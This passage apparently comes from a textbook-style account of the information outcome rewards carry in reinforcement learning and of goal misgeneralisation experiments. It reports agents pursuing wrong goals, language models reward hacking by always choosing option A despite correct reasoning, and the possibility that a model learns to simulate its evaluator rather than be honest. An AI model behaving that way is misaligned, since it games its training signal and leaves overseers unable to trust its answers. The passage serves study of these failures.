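Entropy is only an upper limit on what an outcome reveals about a goal. The table-clearing robot again has three equally likely goals: an empty table, dishes in the dishwasher, and a sensor that reads "empty". On a normal evening all three would be met, so the verdict is certain to be "success" and carries 0 bits. If a napkin covers the camera and the dishes stay on the table, only the sensor goal would be met. The verdict then has a 1/3 chance of being "success" and carries $H(1/3)$, or about 0.92 bits, all of it about the goal. If power cuts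 instead ruin half of all normal evenings at random, each verdict carries a full bit, all of it about the power supply. Telling three equally likely goals apart takes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, so no single pass-or-fail verdict is sure to do it.

### Bits per episode

Language models are a clear example of the shortage of bits. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it has a right answer to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets one verdict.

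Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company of that name, works out a limit for *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes GRPO. After each episode, these methods change the model by

$$\text{update} = A \times \nabla \log P(\text{episode})$$

The second factor, the direction that would make the episode more likely, depends on the episode and the current model but not on the reward function. Any information the update carries about the reward function must therefore come through the advantage $A$, a single number. If $A$ can take $B$ distinguishable values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits of this information, however long the episode or large the model. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the limit is about 1 bit.

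The company used this to predict that reinforcement learning would need very few adjustable parameters. One of its training runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. The researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only a small add-on of about 3 million parameters, and this worked as well as training the whole model. The result fits the argument, though a small add-on might also be enough for another reason. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

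*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares these amounts with what pre-training supplies. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much about the next token, so for most of pre-training each token supplies about 3 bits. Reasoning models in 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, and Ord guesses that agents on the longest software tasks wrote about a million. Reinforcement learning therefore supplied less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and less than 1 bit per million on the longest tasks.

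The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *bits per sample* that learners usually get less than one bit from a pass-or-fail outcome. Suppose a model has to complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability $p$ of 1 in 100,000. Seeing the right answer provides $-\log_2 p$, or 16.6 bits. If the model instead has to guess and learns only whether it was right, each guess provides 0.00018 bits on average. Patel assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, so a model that starts from scratch spends most of its training at pass rates where outcomes carry almost no information. Its progress there is also erratic, because most batches contain no success and a rare success dominates the update for its batch. Patel recommends keeping the pass rate near 50%, for example by giving the model harder tasks as it improves or an opponent of equal strength.

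Seeing the right answer gives a learner at least as much information on average as finding out whether its guess was right, because the right answer also shows whether the guess was right. For example, if a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right one gives 1.49 bits on average, while finding out whether the first was right gives 1 bit. Patel's charts also show outcomes giving more information than right answers once the pass rate is above 50%, but they compare the average information from an outcome with the information from one particular answer.

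All these figures are upper limits. A learner may get much less information from an episode, or none if it never earns a reward, as Thinking Machines notes. The 1-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods, because an algorithm that learns to predict its environment can learn from everything that happens in an episode. Ord adds that a graded score could carry more information than a pass or fail, though perhaps only a few more useful bits.

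Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether the model succeeded at a task nearly always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters for anything. Patel agrees that the bits from reinforcement learning are few but valuable. So a count of bits can rule out learning a lot from a few episodes, but it doesn't show how many episodes are enough to find a good policy.

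### Fitting step rewards to episode totals

Statistical theory gives more definite answers. In the simplest setting, the learner has a log of $n$ episodes, each with $H$ steps. (From here on $H$ is the number of steps, as in the papers below, and no longer the entropy.) The log shows every state $s_h$ and action $a_h$ but only one number $R$ for the whole episode, which is the sum of the hidden step rewards. The learner can estimate the step rewards by least squares:

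$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R_i - \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i)\Big)^2$$

It chooses the candidate reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. This can work because the same steps appear in different combinations.

For example, suppose the kitchen robot handles a plate in two steps. First it rinses the plate or doesn't, and then it puts the plate on the top rack or the bottom rack. The totals are:

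| | Top rack | Bottom rack |
|---|---|---|
| **Rinse** | 7 | 5 |
| **Don't rinse** | 4 | 2 |

Rinsing adds 3 on either rack, and the top rack adds 2 with or without a rinse. This is enough to choose the best actions, but it doesn't settle the step rewards themselves:

| | Rinse | Don't rinse | Top rack | Bottom rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First candidate** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Second candidate** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

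Both candidates reproduce all four totals. The second has moved 1 point from the second step to the first, and no other kind of change is possible. To see why, let $u_i$ be the reward for first action $i$ and $v_j$ the reward for second action $j$, and let $u'_i$ and $v'_j$ be another candidate that gives the same totals. Then $u_i + v_j = u'_i + v'_j$ for every pair, and so

$$u'_i - u_i = v_j - v'_j$$

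The left side doesn't depend on the second action and the right side doesn't depend on the first, so both must equal the same constant.

This is potential shaping again, with the constant as the plate's potential between the two steps, so the constant can't change which actions are best. If the reward for racking a plate can depend on whether the plate is clean, then clean and dirty plates are different states, and each can have its own constant.

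The learner doesn't need to see every combination. If "don't rinse, bottom rack" never occurred in the log, the learner could still predict its total as 5 + 4 − 7 = 2. But if the robot rinsed all the plates it put on the top rack and none of those it put on the bottom, the log would contain only the totals 7 and 2. The learner could tell that rinsing and using the top rack together added 5 points, but not how much of that came from rinsing. Rinsing might be worth 8 points and the top rack −3, in which case the best plan would be to rinse the plates and put them on the bottom rack, which the robot had never tried.

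Least squares also needs the recorded totals to be right on average, which they won't be if napkins on the camera raise some of them.

### Why covering the steps can be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, extended this reasoning to long episodes. Their result depends on *coverage*, or how well the log includes what a new policy would do. They measure it by

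$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{\text{how often the new policy takes action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ at step } h}{\text{how often the logged policy does}}$$

Suppose the logged policy picked one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and its choices didn't affect the state. A new policy that always makes the same 20 choices has $C = 2$, because each of its actions occurs in half of the logged episodes. But its full sequence of choices occurs in only one in $2^{20}$ (about a million) episodes. Researchers had commonly assumed that learning from outcomes would require coverage of whole episodes, which would make it infeasible for long tasks.

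Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of the steps is enough. With totals between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with high probability, at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log N}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. (The formula leaves out a constant and the exact level of confidence.) To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $H^3 C \log N / \varepsilon^2$ episodes. Going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies this by 8 if $C$ and $N$ stay the same, while the number of possible episodes would grow by a factor of a million.

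Errors in the step rewards could cancel in the log but not under a new policy. If the fit credits an early step with 5 points too many and a later one with 5 too few, the total is still right. The proof starts from a state that many logged episodes pass through. Given that state, what happened before it and what happens after it are independent. If the total error before the state varied between episodes, the later errors couldn't consistently cancel it, and the fit would get many totals wrong. So the earlier errors must add up to nearly the same amount in every such episode, and the later errors to nearly the opposite amount, which is the harmless constant from the plate example. The argument can fail at states that the log rarely visits, but the new policy visits those at most $C$ times as often as the logged policy did.

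A learner can fit the step rewards on half of the log, use them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and give the completed data to any algorithm that expects step rewards. This method needs the log to cover every policy that the algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues also analyse a more cautious algorithm, which rates each policy by the worst model that still fits the data. This algorithm needs the log to cover only the best policy.

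The paper concludes that if process supervision does better than outcome supervision in practice, the likely cause is weak algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This is convincing for tasks where many episodes pass through the same states, as they often do for robots, but less so for language models. If every token counts as an action, the state is all the text so far, so once two texts differ, they never reach the same state again. Covering the last step then means covering the whole episode, as the paper acknowledges.

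### Advantages as step rewards

A learner that can restart the environment from any point has another way to turn outcomes into step rewards. It can take a step, let some policy $\mu$ finish the episode many times, and average the outcomes. The average is called $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\mu$ from then on. The value of following $\mu$ from the start is $V^\mu(s)$, and the difference is the *advantage*:

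$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

(GRPO's advantage is a rough version of this for whole answers, with the group's average in place of $V^\mu$.) Several groups have trained step-level reward models on estimates of $Q^\mu$ or $A^\mu$. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a correct choice whatever $\mu$ is, because if $J(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy $\pi$, then

$$\text{average total advantage under } \pi = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

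Since $J(\mu)$ is the same for every $\pi$, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return.

This doesn't hold for $Q^\mu$. In an example adapted from the paper, the robot first chooses the dishwasher or the sink, which earns no reward, and then works carefully or carelessly. At the dishwasher, careful work earns 1 and careless work earns 0. At the sink, careful work earns 2/3 and careless work earns 1/2. Let $\mu$ be a robot that always chooses the dishwasher and always works carelessly.

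| | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Dishwasher, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Sink, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Sink, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A robot trained on Q-values would choose the sink and lose 1/3. The Q-value of going to the sink already includes the 1/2 that $\mu$ would earn there, and the second step then counts it again. Subtracting $V^\mu$ removes the double counting. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential, so it ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward.

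### When the total hides what the steps show

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the learner has no log and has to collect its own episodes. The paper's positive result is much like the previous one, but replaces $C$ with *coverability*, the coverage that the best possible log would give for every policy under consideration. If coverability is low, the number of episodes needed again grows only polynomially with their length, roughly as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

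Without low coverability, outcomes can be exponentially worse than step rewards, even when an episode has only two steps. Chen and colleagues prove this with a hidden direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space. The learner has a long list of candidate directions and knows that $v$ is one of them. At the first step it picks a candidate $a$, and the second step comes with a reward that also depends on $a$. The average rewards are

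$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 + a\cdot v + b(a)\big] \qquad\qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - a\cdot v\big]$$

The product $a \cdot v$ increases as $a$ gets closer to $v$, and the bonus $b(a)$ is 1/3 if $a = v$ and 0 otherwise.

A learner that sees $r_2$ finds out how close it was. Each pick gives one linear equation for the $d$ unknown numbers in $v$. Without noise, $d$ suitable picks would be enough to solve for $v$, and with noise the learner needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. But in the total, the two terms that depend on closeness cancel:

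$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}b(a)$$

Each test returns a pass or a fail. The right candidate passes 78% of the time, and every wrong one passes 67% of the time, however close it is to the right one. The learner can therefore only test the candidates one after another, several times each, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, $d$. With 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million candidates.

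Chen and colleagues also show that a learner which collects its own data can get stuck if it fits a reward model first and then explores on the basis of that model. In their example there are two steps, and only the second offers a choice that matters, between actions A and B. The learner considers two reward functions:

| | First step | Then A | Then B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
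| **True rewards** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| **False rewards** | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Suppose the learner tries B first and gets 0.39. Both reward functions fit perfectly, since the false one only moves 0.20 from the first step to the second. If the learner settles on the false one, B looks better than A, so it chooses B again. The new episode also fits both, and the learner never tries A. It loses only 0.01 per episode, but more episodes will never correct the mistake.

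The exploration method in this example is already optimistic, favouring actions whose long-run value might be high, but it treats the fitted step rewards as correct. The paper's own algorithm chooses the reward model and the values together, and gives extra weight to combinations with a high predicted total. Here it would favour the true rewards, which give a predicted total of 0.40, and would therefore try A. The outcome would then rule out the false rewards. The method of Jia and colleagues also fits the reward model first, but it avoids this failure because it assumes a log that already contains enough episodes with A.

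### The price of a single number

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) found how much a learner loses when it learns from fixed logs that show total rewards instead of step rewards. The paper assumes that each step reward is between 0 and 1, so the total for an episode of $H$ steps is at most $H$. The recorded total may be noisy, as long as it is correct on average and stays between 0 and $H$. For example, a 20-step episode with a true total of 10 might be recorded as 0 half the time and 20 the other half.

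Their algorithm fits the step rewards and the values together, and prefers low estimates where the data leave room for doubt. If the candidate functions are rich enough to include the true ones, it finds a policy whose return falls short of the best by at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. In their hardest cases, each step has a single state and two actions, and nothing about the environment is random except the recorded total. Even so, every algorithm falls short by at least a constant times $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ in some of these cases.

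A rough calculation gives the same result. If the noise in the totals is about as large as $H$, the learner can estimate the value of each action from $n$ episodes only to within about $H/\sqrt{n}$. It may therefore pick the slightly worse action at a large fraction of the $H$ steps and lose about $H/\sqrt{n}$ each time, for a total loss of about $H^2/\sqrt{n}$.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The known minimum with step rewards is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. So one total per episode costs one extra factor of $H$, and doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the data requirement by 16 instead of 8. (If the totals are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes $H\sqrt{C/n}$, which improves on the $H^{3/2}$ of Jia and colleagues.)

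Comparisons between pairs of episodes can replace the totals without changing the dependence on $H$, $C$ and $n$, but the constant may be huge. Jia and colleagues' error bound for comparisons contains a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. They attribute this factor to the usual model of how people choose. With $\beta = 1$ and two returns that differ by 20, the model predicts that a person will pick the worse episode about once in 485 million comparisons. Because the person almost always picks the better episode, a learner can infer little from the choices about how much better it is.

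### A lock with twenty switches

So far the outcome has been a sum, so that a good step raises it whatever else happens. Ren and Xie also consider outcomes that require every step to succeed. Each step has a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the outcome is the product:

$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_H$$

For example, a combination lock might have 20 switches, each either up or down, and open only if all 20 are right. A log of random attempts includes each position of each switch about half the time, so coverage is as good as in the earlier example, with $C = 2$. But each attempt has only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of opening the lock. A log of 1,000 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of containing a success, and without one the learner can rule out at most 1,000 combinations.

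Ren and Xie prove that for any learner there is a combination for which its average shortfall is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\big)$$

where the shortfall is the difference between its chance of opening the lock and that of someone who knows the combination. With 20 switches, getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 logged attempts, and each additional switch doubles the number. The count of bits agrees. Finding the combination takes 20 bits, and a random attempt supplies about 0.00002, so the learner needs around a million attempts.

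The difficulty comes entirely from what the lock returns:

| What comes back after an attempt | Attempts that are enough to find the combination |
|---|---|
| A click from each switch that is right | 1 |
| The number of switches that are right | 21 |
| Only whether the lock opens | 1,048,575 in the worst case |

In the first row, any switch that doesn't click belongs in the other position. In the second, the learner makes one attempt and then flips the switches one at a time to see whether the number goes up or down. In the third, it has to try combinations until the lock opens or only one is left untried.

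Many real outcomes are between the second row and the third. A proof checker rejects a proof with one bad step just as it rejects a proof with twenty. A test program that reports how many of 20 independent tests passed is closer to a sum, so its user can learn from a partly correct program.

How bad an all-or-nothing outcome is also depends on where the learner starts:

| Chance of getting each of 20 steps right | Chance that the whole episode succeeds | Bits per outcome |
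|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.00002 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.94 |

When a policy already gets 95% of the steps right, a pass-or-fail outcome carries almost one bit of information, the maximum possible, though a failure still doesn't show which step went wrong. Pre-training puts language models in roughly this position, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that they can learn from so few bits because they need only a small, precisely targeted change.

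Ren and Xie also look for combination rules that are less extreme than the product. They measure how much information a rule destroys by comparing two quantities for each pair of candidate reward functions: how much the step rewards differ, and how much the outcomes differ on logged episodes. The worst ratio between them is

$$\kappa = \max_{r \neq r'} \frac{\text{average of } \sum_h (r_h - r'_h)^2}{\text{average of } (R - R')^2}$$

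Two locks might need opposite positions of one switch and the same positions of all the others. Their step rewards differ in every attempt, so the numerator is 1. Their outcomes differ for only two combinations in 1,048,576, so the ratio is already 524,288. If $\kappa$ is moderate, the learner knows the rule, and a similar measure for the algorithm's intermediate calculations is also moderate, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially. The paper doesn't settle which useful outcomes meet these conditions.

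### How the results fit together

One paper finds that outcomes are nearly as good as step rewards, and the other two find cases where they are exponentially worse. There is no contradiction, since the results make different assumptions:

| Result | Source of the episodes | How steps combine | Coverage | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | fixed log | sum | good at every step | polynomial in $H$ |
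| Chen and colleagues, positive result | learner's own choices | sum | some log would cover every policy | polynomial in $H$ |
| Chen and colleagues, hidden direction | learner's own choices | sum | no log covers every policy well | exponential in $d$ |
| Ren and Xie, totals | fixed log | sum | good at every step | about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ren and Xie, lock | fixed log | product | good at every step | about $2^H$ |

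The hidden direction violates the coverage assumption because each candidate leads to its own second state, so any log spread over 640 million candidates contains almost no information about most of them. With step rewards, the learner doesn't need coverage, because the rewards follow a simple formula that it can learn well enough from about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The total reward reflects only the part of the formula that doesn't help until the learner tries the right candidate.

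The lock breaks the assumption that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. Giving the robot a memory, as with the two cupboards earlier, restores the sum. The state now records whether every switch so far is right, and the robot gets 1 point at the last step if the record is clean and the last switch is right too. The theorem of Jia and colleagues then applies. But the robot reaches the last step with a clean record and sets the last switch correctly in only one logged attempt in 1,048,576, while the best policy does so every time. The coverage number $C$ therefore rises from 2 to 1,048,576, and the guarantee again requires millions of episodes.

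## Experiments where training success fits more than one goal

A mathematical proof can show that several goals fit the same outcomes, but finding out which one a trained agent pursues requires an experiment. Researchers usually train an agent in a setting where two goals always coincide, then test it in one where they don't. If the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for the wrong goal, they call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

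### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in the style of Sonic. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the game's designers built it to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A program can therefore generate any number of different levels, but the coin was at the far right in all of them.

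Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. An agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been correct, but reaching the coin had always coincided with reaching the right-hand end.

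An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen if the agent couldn't see the coin. Their agents hit the coin more often than that, so the coin had some influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found almost no influence. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

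The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, and rarer still when they did so in a larger share of levels.

Even "get to the right-hand end" fits more than one goal, because training levels end at a wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, agents that reached it kept going right and passed through it in all 114 trials. This suggests that they had learned to move right, not to reach the wall. But the agents also had a *critic*, a component that estimates during training how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have given the wrong answer.

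### How this differs from a faulty signal

The boat that circled in a lagoon for points had a faulty signal, since it earned a high score without finishing the race. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores poorly on the same reward it trained on. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in cases like CoinRun as underspecified, not incorrect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes the two problems and uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. A better scoring rule would have helped the boat, but CoinRun's rule already rewards the right thing, so the agent needs different training levels.

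Correct feedback after training may not help either. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training, it often had a companion bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow that bot. The researchers then paired it with a bot that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent followed this bot too, even though it could observe the penalties it kept receiving, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

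Success in training can also fit both the goal of being honest and the goal of simulating the evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent may learn the second goal instead of the first, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

### Cutting down every tree

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment where success means gaining a resource. An agent on a small grid gets 1 point for each tree it chops down. There is room for ten trees, and whenever there are fewer, the chance that a new one grows in a given step depends on the number $n$ still standing:

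$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance is 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent therefore earns the most in the long run by leaving most of the trees alone.

The agent learned while it worked, in 256 copies of a world that never reset. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its rewards fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Then it became skilled enough to clear most of the copies, and for a long time it earned almost nothing. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees, and later to chop only when at least seven were standing. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth on bare ground to zero, the trees never came back.

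In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin, but here the agent's own progress created the situation in which the two goals called for different behaviour. Someone might object that the agent had no wrong goal and just hadn't learned yet what happens when the trees are gone. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't settle this, because it counts an agent as having a goal if its behaviour achieves that goal well, whatever goes on inside the agent.

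### What breaks the tie

When the reward fits two goals equally well, which one the learner adopts depends on chance and on its *inductive biases*, its built-in preferences among equally good explanations, which come from things like the network's design and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that offer success more often. In one of their mazes, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

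These preferences are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. Both teams used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so knowing the type of network is not enough to predict which feature an agent will follow.

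In a much larger experiment than the earlier ones, Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most trained on one object and then another. The researchers then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, which included some colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that these scores determine the agent's choices in the same way that returns determine people's choices between episodes in the usual model of comparisons. When they fitted the scores on some pairs and tested them on others, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of cases. This is surprising because nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

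The order of training also affected agents' final preferences, because agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If both goals were red, for example, the agent came to value red more, and it valued the new shape less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. This suggests that when training success fits more than one goal, which one the agent comes to prefer is partly predictable, at least for small agents whose training history is fully known.

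### When the correct answer is always A

Language models could behave differently, because they begin reinforcement learning with a lot of knowledge about what people want. In an early example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which a computer asks for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?" But this test used only examples, with no training on a success signal.

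In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used a design closer to CoinRun's. They turned 1,266 grade-school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them with GRPO. For some models, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward for a correct answer was deserved, but "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same rewards. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled.

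Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right, little better than guessing. After training with shuffled answers, it got 82% right. Several other models collapsed in the same way, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since some models that collapsed were larger than some that didn't fully collapse.

Many of the models that chose A could still do the maths. One model, asked for the difference in price between two juice boxes, correctly worked out that it was 2 dollars, which was option D, and then chose A. Another language model, acting as judge, found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of this model's answers, while a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found 19%.

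The habit also carried over to other subjects. On 50 general questions about topics such as biology and logic, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled answers. When Mishra and colleagues asked it to choose a career, it picked "earning money by killing people" 84% of the time when this was option A, and never when it was option B. The choice depended on the option's position rather than on a preference for killing, but this result comes from only one prompt and one model.

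The training method may have made the shortcut easier to learn. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before their reasoning. They didn't reason first until the third stage, and by then they may already have learned to choose A. The models also answered one question at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents that take many steps learn this kind of shortcut.

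### Whether varied training data solves the problem

One objection is that real training data is more varied than this. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels made a large difference. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, the agents could then find it anywhere.

Other tasks need more variety. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. The mouse kept running to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A version of the task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while one with cheese on a dish needed only 1%.

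Rare counterexamples may not be enough to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the wrong one call for different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of the levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. For example, if the best return in every maze is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner still averages at least 0.99.

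Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make better use of rare levels by training more often on those where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, was high. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the method selects the informative mazes without anyone needing to know what distinguishes them. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

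In the corner task, all versions of the method worked when 1% of mazes were informative. The best version worked in every task at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return exactly. When the method instead estimated that return from the agent's own attempts, one version did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests, because the agent rarely did well enough on the informative levels to reveal how much return it was missing.

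The method also assumes that the reward is reliable on those rare levels. For the table-clearing robot, one of the most informative evenings is when a napkin covers the camera. The camera-based reward is wrong on such evenings, so more practice on them would teach the robot to cover the camera.

Adding variety late may not undo what a model has already learned. Mishra and colleagues trained their always-A models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered well on maths, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still chose A on about 84% of the general questions in two of its three runs.

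So varied data can solve the problem if, early enough in training, it includes enough correctly judged situations in which the goals lead to different behavior. It is hard to know which situations those are. CoinRun's designers wanted variety and generated endless levels, but they left the coin in the same place. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns before a pandemic to book restaurants whenever someone wants to see a friend. Its designers would not have thought to include a pandemic in its training. It is still unclear how often this causes trouble in practice, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

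### Keeping several goals and asking

Another approach is to have the learner keep several explanations of its success and have a person choose the right one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method of this kind for classifying images and text. Suppose all the cows in the training photos stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier can get every photo right using either the animal or the background. Its answer for a photo of a cow in the desert would show which one it uses, and a person could label that photo "cow" to show that it should use the animal.

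The method trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*, each of which must classify the labelled photos correctly. The heads are also trained on unlabelled photos from the new setting to make their answers statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict another's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because two heads could use the same feature and give opposite answers. A person then labels a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

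Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photos. In the training photos, every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the method got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Using a person's labels to choose between the separate networks raised their score only to 36.0%, because both had learned to rely on the background. With 4 labels from the new setting, the method beat two alternatives that used 128. In another task, one label was enough to choose the right head.

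Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the same idea to the coin. Their agent, ACE, first trained on ordinary levels and then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any rewards there. From this it produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right-hand end. It then presents an image of success under each, and a person picks the correct one, which takes one bit of feedback. After more training with the chosen reward function, the researchers tested the agent on 50,000 levels:

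| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates without asking | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one bit of feedback | 71.7% |

ACE also turned back for coins it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But this is only one game, and the algorithm that produced the candidates belongs to a company where two of the researchers work, so outsiders can't check how it narrowed the possibilities down to two. That step is the hardest part, since one bit can only choose between the two candidates once the algorithm has produced them.

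Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied this step in image classification. They assumed that the best available candidate always gets chosen, so any failure had to come from the candidates. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the two features were unrelated in the unlabelled images, while a rival method worked best when the features always indicated different answers. With a less suitable mix of images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best combination of network design and earlier training instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Asking for more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve results.

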